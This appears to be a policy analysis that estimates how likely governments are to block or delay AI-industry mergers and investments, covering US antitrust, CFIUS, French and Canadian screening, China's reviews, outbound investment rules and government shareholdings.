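OpenAI and Anthropic have large foreign investors but no foreign controlling owner. Competition authorities would therefore review a merger between them, and CFIUS would review it only if a foreign investor gained control or special rights. Mistral and Cohere are the most likely targets for a foreign buyer because they are the smallest. Soltys reports that Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of €21 billion, so any of the largest American technology companies could afford it.

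Anthropic's listing valued it at $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). At that price, hardly any company could buy it without issuing an enormous number of shares.

### Cross-border AI deals since 2024

| Buyer | Target | Announced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (US) | Run:ai (Israel), software for managing AI chips | April 2024 | Closed December 30, 2024 |
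| AMD (US) | Silo AI (Finland), AI models and services | July 2024 | Closed after 33 days |
| SoftBank (Japan) | Graphcore (UK), AI chips | July 2024 | Closed |
| G42 (UAE) | Minority stake in Cerebras (US), AI chips | 2024 | CFIUS cleared it in March 2025 |
| SoftBank (Japan) | Ampere (US), processors | March 2025 | Closed November 2025 |
| Meta (US) | Manus (Singapore, founded in China) | December 2025 | China prohibited it in April 2026 |
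| Grab (Singapore) | Infermove (China), delivery robots | January 2026 | No known objection |
| Cohere (Canada) | Aleph Alpha (Germany), AI models | April 2026 | Signed in September, approvals pending |

Governments stopped one of the eight deals, and it was one of the two whose target had Chinese origins. The list comes from news reports, which tend to overrepresent failures, so the true rate is probably below one in eight.

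Graphcore, based in Bristol, was once Britain's best-known challenger to Nvidia. The companies announced the purchase on July 11, 2024, after completing it, so outsiders can't tell how long any British review took. The government has published no order blocking the deal or attaching conditions.

The CFIUS review of G42's investment in Cerebras changed the deal but did not stop it. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, was already an investor in Cerebras and its main customer, providing 87 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2024. The companies notified CFIUS of G42's plan to buy more shares, and later changed the terms so that G42 would get non-voting shares. CFIUS cleared the investment at the end of March 2025. Cerebras had to postpone its stock market listing, which mattered more to it than the change in voting rights.

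Cohere and Aleph Alpha call their deal a merger, but a source told BetaKit, Soltys's publication, that Cohere is the larger company and in effect the buyer. The combined company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and the German retail group Schwarz, an Aleph Alpha shareholder, has pledged to invest €500 million in it. Soltys reports that the companies expected to close before the end of 2026. Cohere (2026) also promised to invest in Canada and Germany and to adopt governance safeguards for "digital sovereignty". These promises resemble the ones that screening offices ask for. Because the companies made them in advance, an approval may be counted as unconditional in the statistics.

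### Estimates for five kinds of deal

These ranges are judgments that start from the closest class of past cases. They cover announced deals, and a deal counts as stopped if its contract expires while an approval is missing.

| Deal | Main reviewers | Closest class | Chance that governments stop it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading US developers merge | US, EU and UK competition authorities | Mergers of close rivals in a concentrated market | 25% to 60% | 12 to 18 months |
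| A US company buys a European, British, Canadian or Israeli developer | National screening offices and competition authorities | US buyers in the EU | 1% to 5%, or 15% to 40% for a company like Mistral | 1 to 9 months |
| A US company buys a developer with Chinese founders or assets | China's security review; the buyer must also obey US outbound rules | Purchases of Chinese-linked AI and robotics companies worth over $1 billion | 20% to 60% if it has left China, over 80% if it has not | 2 to 12 months, and an order can follow closing |
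| Gulf or Japanese investors buy a minority stake in a US developer | CFIUS | Notices from the UAE and Japan | 1% to 5% | 1 to 8 months |
| A developer buys a chip maker that sells in China | SAMR, and US and EU competition authorities | Chip deals at SAMR | 3% to 25% | 12 to 18 months |

### Two American developers merge

Companies reported 260 deals to the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department in November 2026, up from 202 in October (Robinson 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*). The agencies let nearly all such deals close after the first 30 days. In fiscal 2023 they made a "second request", a demand for documents that opens an in-depth review, in 37 of 1,805 deals, or 2 percent.

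A merger of two leading developers would almost certainly be among the 2 percent. Under their 2023 guidelines, the agencies measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares. They presume a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a total above 1,800. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' shares, so combining companies with 25 and 15 percent of a market would raise it by 750 points.

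The agencies must still persuade a judge, and the outcome would depend on how the court defined the market. Developers could argue that they compete with free models, including Chinese ones, and that their customers switch easily. They could also argue that the target would otherwise fail, but courts accept that defense only if no other buyer would harm competition less. The agencies are still willing to sue under President Trump. Robinson reports that on November 13 the FTC and 13 states announced a suit to block a $3.5 billion merger of veterinary suppliers.

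The American AI deals of 2026 went through quickly. SpaceX bought xAI on February 2. On June 16 it agreed to buy Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, for $60 billion in shares (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*), and the deal closed on August 14 (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). The 59 days between signing and closing left little time for a second request from antitrust regulators. But neither deal is a good test of how regulators would treat a merger between frontier developers, because Musk already controlled xAI and Cursor was mainly a customer and distributor of other companies' models.

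Foreign competition authorities can review American deals too. Between May 2024 and March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority closed five merger inquiries into AI partnerships: Microsoft's with Mistral, Inflection and OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. It intervened in none of them, and in four it concluded that it had no power to act. It took 15 months to reach that conclusion in the Microsoft–OpenAI inquiry. Zero interventions in five cases is consistent with a true rate as high as 38 percent, and a full merger would be harder to clear than a partnership.

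The developers have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them slow down AI development together without merging. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the request in those words. Its response is modest evidence that it would not welcome a merger between the leaders either. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that a senior American official had earlier seemed more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them. An exemption would probably make mergers less likely, since companies that could coordinate legally would have one less reason to combine.

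### An American company buys a European, British, Canadian or Israeli developer

American buyers have a good record with European screening offices, so a stopping rate of a few percent is a high estimate for a small developer. Merger control is more likely than screening to delay a deal, even when the target is tiny. Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai needed clearance from the American and EU authorities, and an antitrust investigation by the Justice Department held it up for eight months, according to the news agency JNS. Nvidia's share price rose by more than 70 percent during the wait, which increased the payout to Run:ai's staff, who were taking part of the price in shares.

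Mistral is a different case because France often attaches conditions to foreign takeovers and has refused American buyers before. In 2020 it stopped Teledyne from buying Photonis, which makes night-vision equipment, and in 2023 it stopped Flowserve from taking over two French valve makers, one of which supplied parts for nuclear submarines. Mistral sells itself as an alternative for customers who don't want to depend on American or Chinese suppliers, so an American owner would remove much of the French state's reason to support it. The chance of an announced deal failing is 15 to 40 percent, rather than higher, because a buyer would be unlikely to announce one without first sounding out the government.

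The chance that an American company buys Mistral by the end of 2028 depends more on whether the companies reach an agreement than on whether France stops it, at least over the ranges tested here. Suppose there is a 6 percent chance of an agreement by then, a nine-month review and a 25 percent chance that France stops the deal. Only agreements reached in the first 16 of the 25 months could close in time, which is 64 percent of them if every month is equally likely. The chance of a completed purchase is then 0.06 × 0.64 × 0.75 = 2.9 percent. If the chance that France stops the deal is 15 or 40 percent instead, the result is 3.3 or 2.3 percent. If the chance of an agreement is 2 or 12 percent instead, the result is 1 or 5.8 percent.

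Canada can review any foreign purchase for national security, and the review may take 200 days, or longer if the buyer agrees. A purchase of Cohere would probably be reviewed, for the same reasons as a purchase of Mistral. Israel has no general law for screening purchases of private technology companies, so an Israeli developer faces mainly competition review.

For many smaller developers, the hard part of being acquired is finding a buyer. Calcalist's *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 after Nvidia deal falls through* says that AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models, held advanced talks with Nvidia at a reported price of $2 billion to $3 billion, but they ended without a deal. By April 2026 AI21 was talking to Nebius, an AI infrastructure company. In May it cut most of its workforce and turned to building AI agents, Calcalist reported. Nothing suggests that any government played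 a role.

The estimate for this kind of deal should be higher if the target supplies a defence ministry or if its government has invested in it. It should be lower if the target is running out of money, because the government may then have to choose between accepting a foreign owner and letting it close.

### An American company buys a developer with Chinese founders or assets

The estimate of one in three for large purchases rests on the Manus and ABB Robotics prohibitions. The United States also impedes these deals by restricting what its citizens and companies may invest in Chinese AI.

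The current rule, which took effect on January 2, 2025, covers American investments in companies connected to China that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. For AI, it prohibits investments in developers of models that are built for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use or are trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Investors must notify the Treasury of deals involving some less powerful models, generally within 30 days after closing.

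The US Treasury doesn't approve or refuse these outbound investments. Investors have to work out whether a deal is legal and face penalties for getting it wrong, so the program produces no count of blocked deals. The only useful public figure is in the Treasury's proposal for a new rule, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), which reports about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, or roughly 57 a year. There is no public count of the investments that Americans dropped because of the prohibition.

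Congress wrote the program into law in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The act requires the Treasury to issue new or updated regulations by March 13, 2027, and the current rule stays in force until they take effect, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). The Treasury published its proposal on October 22, 2026, and is accepting comments until December 7.

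| | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI developers | Prohibited or notifiable, depending on use and computing power | Prohibited for any AI system |
| What counts as AI | No definition of AI that controls robots | Anything that runs on a model, including agents, robots, self-driving cars and drones |
| What makes a company Chinese | Mainly its headquarters, registration, ownership and finances | Also the place of its main business activities, or Chinese direction of its management |
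| Countries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | Also Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |

WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) describes the proposed flat prohibition on AI investments. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* covers the wider definitions and suggests that the Treasury dropped the computing thresholds because no single benchmark could keep up with the technology. The proposal exempts investments of $50,000 or less and many purely financial ones, such as stock purchases (Wiseman and Tang, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, 2026).

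Rhodium Group links the proposal to widen the test for which companies count as Chinese to the case of Manus. When the American fund Benchmark invested in Manus in 2025, the Treasury struggled to justify a review because the start-up had moved its registration to Singapore. Under the proposed test, a company with a Singapore address whose engineers still work in China would count as Chinese.

The current rule makes an exception for a buyer that acquires all the Chinese-held shares in a company and leaves it with no qualifying ties to China. If the final rule keeps that exception, an American company could still legally buy a developer that has left China. American companies could not buy a developer whose main work remains there, even if the Chinese government approved the sale. The US restrictions therefore fall mainly on developers that stay in China, while the Chinese government objects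 most to those that leave.

*China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that Chinese founders are canceling plans to move abroad, sell to foreign companies or raise American and European money. Fewer of these deals will probably reach an agreement, so forecasters should expect few further prohibitions in the official record.

The text of the final American rule and of China's draft export catalogue would change the estimate most. The estimate should be near the bottom of the range for a developer whose founders and staff have all left China and whose code was written outside the country.

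### Gulf or Japanese investors buy into an American developer

Investors from the United Arab Emirates filed 61 notices with CFIUS, and none led to a presidential order, which is consistent with a true rate of such orders of up to 4 percent. Japanese investors filed 62 notices from 2023 to 2025, and the only order against them was over US Steel. They also filed the most short-form declarations over those years, 45, according to Kirkland & Ellis.

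Many of the 61 Emirati notices probably concerned less sensitive businesses than an AI developer, so the Emirati record is limited evidence of how a bid for one would fare. The United Arab Emirates ranked third by notices in 2025 but was not among the five largest sources of deals for American companies with critical technologies, which were Japan, France, Israel, Germany and the United Kingdom.

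The form of an investment affects how CFIUS treats it. Under CFIUS rules, a holding of 10 percent or less bought solely as a passive investment does not count as control. CFIUS can also review a non-controlling stake in a company with critical technology or sensitive data, but only if the stake brings a board seat or observer, access to non-public technical information, or a say in decisions about the technology. A fund that wants financial returns can give up those rights, as G42 gave up its votes in Cerebras. CFIUS's 2025 report mentions proxy agreements for the first time, according to Kirkland & Ellis. Under these agreements, the investor keeps the economic benefit while trustees acceptable to CFIUS exercise its votes.

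Stock market listings make passive stakes even easier, because foreign funds can buy shares in Anthropic or SpaceX without negotiating with the company. These purchases will rarely appear in the screening statistics unless the funds seek special rights.

No Gulf or Japanese investor has tried to buy a leading American AI developer outright. The nearest precedent is Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, which involved an allied buyer and a less sensitive target. The United States first banned that deal, then allowed it under heavy conditions. The chance that the United States would stop a purchase of control over a leading developer is probably well above half, almost always because the risk of a block would deter buyers from making an offer.

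SoftBank's $6.5 billion purchase of the American processor designer Ampere is an intermediate case. It closed in November 2025, about eight months after it was announced, which shows that a Japanese buyer can acquire an entire American chip company, but Ampere was not a leader in AI.

An investor's links to China would change the estimate more than anything else. Since February 2025, American policy has been to make investment easier for allies and partners that keep a verifiable distance from foreign adversaries. G42 promised to cut its Chinese ties before CFIUS cleared its investment in Cerebras. An investor that shares data centers or staff with Chinese companies should be near the top of the range or above it.

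### A developer buys a chip maker that sells in China

Several developers now design their own chips, and one of them might buy a chip company. Whether China can delay the purchase depends first on the buyer's sales there. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. If either bought a chip designer, the companies would not have to file with SAMR, because only the target would have large Chinese sales. Meta would probably have to file for the same purchase because it earns revenue from Chinese advertisers.

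SAMR could still call in the deal, and its past call-ins suggest it would be inclined to. It would have leverage over any buyer that wanted to keep the target's Chinese revenue.

The low end of the range, 3 percent, is close to the share of all chip deals at SAMR in which the contract expired before approval. The high end, 25 percent, comes from the table of 24 well-known deals. China decided last in 12 of them, and three of those 12 contracts expired. Conditions are more likely than failure, and a developer might find them harder to accept than a chip company would. A promise to keep supplying Chinese customers would conflict with American export controls, and with the purpose of the deal if the developer wanted the chips for itself.

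Rival developers would object too, because they might lose a supplier. The FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm partly because Nvidia's competitors depended on Arm's designs. An AI developer that bought a major supplier of chips to its rivals would face the same argument from US, EU and UK regulators. The estimate should be lower if the chip company has few outside customers, and higher the more rival developers use its products.

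### Government shareholdings

A government that owns part of a company can influence a sale without reviewing it. In August 2025 the United States took a stake of about 10 percent in the chip maker Intel. The government agreed not to take a board seat, but it received the right to buy a further 5 percent cheaply if Intel gave up majority ownership of its factories. That term makes selling the factories more expensive, an effect that merger statistics don't include.

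The US government has since taken stakes in nine quantum-computing companies, according to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI reportedly suggested that the government take a 5 percent stake in it, which would have been worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. The discussions were at an early stage, and the plan might need an act of Congress.

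President Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading AI labs in an interview published on October 1. When asked about taking shares in them, as the government did with Intel, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake. At Anthropic's listing price, a 5 percent stake would be worth $65 billion.

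The size of a government stake matters less than its terms. An ordinary 5 percent holding wouldn't let the government veto a merger, but it would give officials a reason to ask about one. A golden share like the one in US Steel could include a veto over a sale or a move abroad. In the statistics, a merger the government vetoed as a shareholder would look like a deal the companies never made. A government that profits from a rising share price also has a financial reason to approve a merger that would raise it.

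### Reasons to expect more intervention, or less

The past rates come mostly from companies that matter less to governments than a frontier AI developer would. Neither the United States nor Britain has prohibited a deal involving a company that trains leading models, so past cases don't show how governments would treat the sale of one.

Officials' conduct elsewhere suggests that they would intervene in these deals more often than the usual rates imply. In 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on an Anthropic model and later removed them, Deutscher reports. The Treasury's October proposal treats any Chinese AI system as a security matter. Kirkland & Ellis expect CFIUS to give AI infrastructure, including data centers, disproportionate attention. Hashim and colleagues describe growing fear that AI will soon be able to develop its own successors. If officials believed this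 about a developer's AI, the usual approval rate would be a poor guide to whether they would let someone buy the company.

Governments may intervene less because they want their own companies to win. Cohere's chief executive presented the Aleph Alpha deal as creating a "Canadian-German champion", and the German and Canadian governments have little reason to stop a merger that keeps both companies out of American ownership. Stan reports that President Trump opposes AI regulation because he thinks it could put companies out of business. The same reasoning could lead his administration to accept a merger that it thought would help an American developer stay ahead of China.

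The two arguments mostly concern different deals. A government that wants a national champion will resist its sale to foreigners but tolerate its buying companies at home or in friendly countries. Dinc and Erel found that pattern in European mergers from two decades ago, and France's refusals of American buyers and the terms imposed on Nippon Steel fit the pattern too. A forecaster should therefore raise the historical rate of intervention, perhaps severalfold, when a foreign buyer seeks control of a leading developer, and keep the rate or lower it slightly when a champion buys a smaller foreign company.

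A merger between two American leaders fits neither pattern neatly. It would create a stronger national champion, but the government is a large AI customer and could no longer make the two companies compete for its contracts. The range of 25 to 60 percent is wide mainly because of this conflict. Cohere's purchase of Aleph Alpha will be the first useful evidence on smaller champions. Approval without conditions within a few months would support the view that governments treat them leniently.

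### Concentration without mergers

Research on the industry's structure bears mainly on whether developers will want to merge. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, because training a model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little. In the later *Concentrating Intelligence*, they described fierce competition among the leaders but still expected economies of scale to push towards concentration. They also worried about vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production, such as chips, cloud services and models.

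Rising costs may force some developers out of the market, but a developer can leave without selling itself. Suppose five developers have 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of the market, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,250. If the largest buys the smallest, the index rises to 2,850. If the smallest closes instead and the others divide its customers in proportion to their size, the index rises to 2,654. The market ends up nearly as concentrated as it would after the acquisition, but authorities have no deal to review.

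AI21's retreat is a small example of this. A company can also stop being an independent competitor without a merger filing through a license-and-hire deal, such as Nvidia's with Groq. Estimating how many companies will train frontier models in 2028 therefore requires estimating exits as well as mergers.

Governments could also concentrate the industry themselves. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the US President uses emergency powers to shut down the trailing American developers' advanced projects and transfer most of their computing power to the leader. The leader's share of the world's AI computing power rises from about 20 to 50 percent. *AI 2027* gives no probability for this step, and no past review case resembles it. The most similar government actions are the Dutch minister's order over Nexperia and the American stake in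 Intel, both carried out under powers unrelated to merger control or foreign-investment screening.
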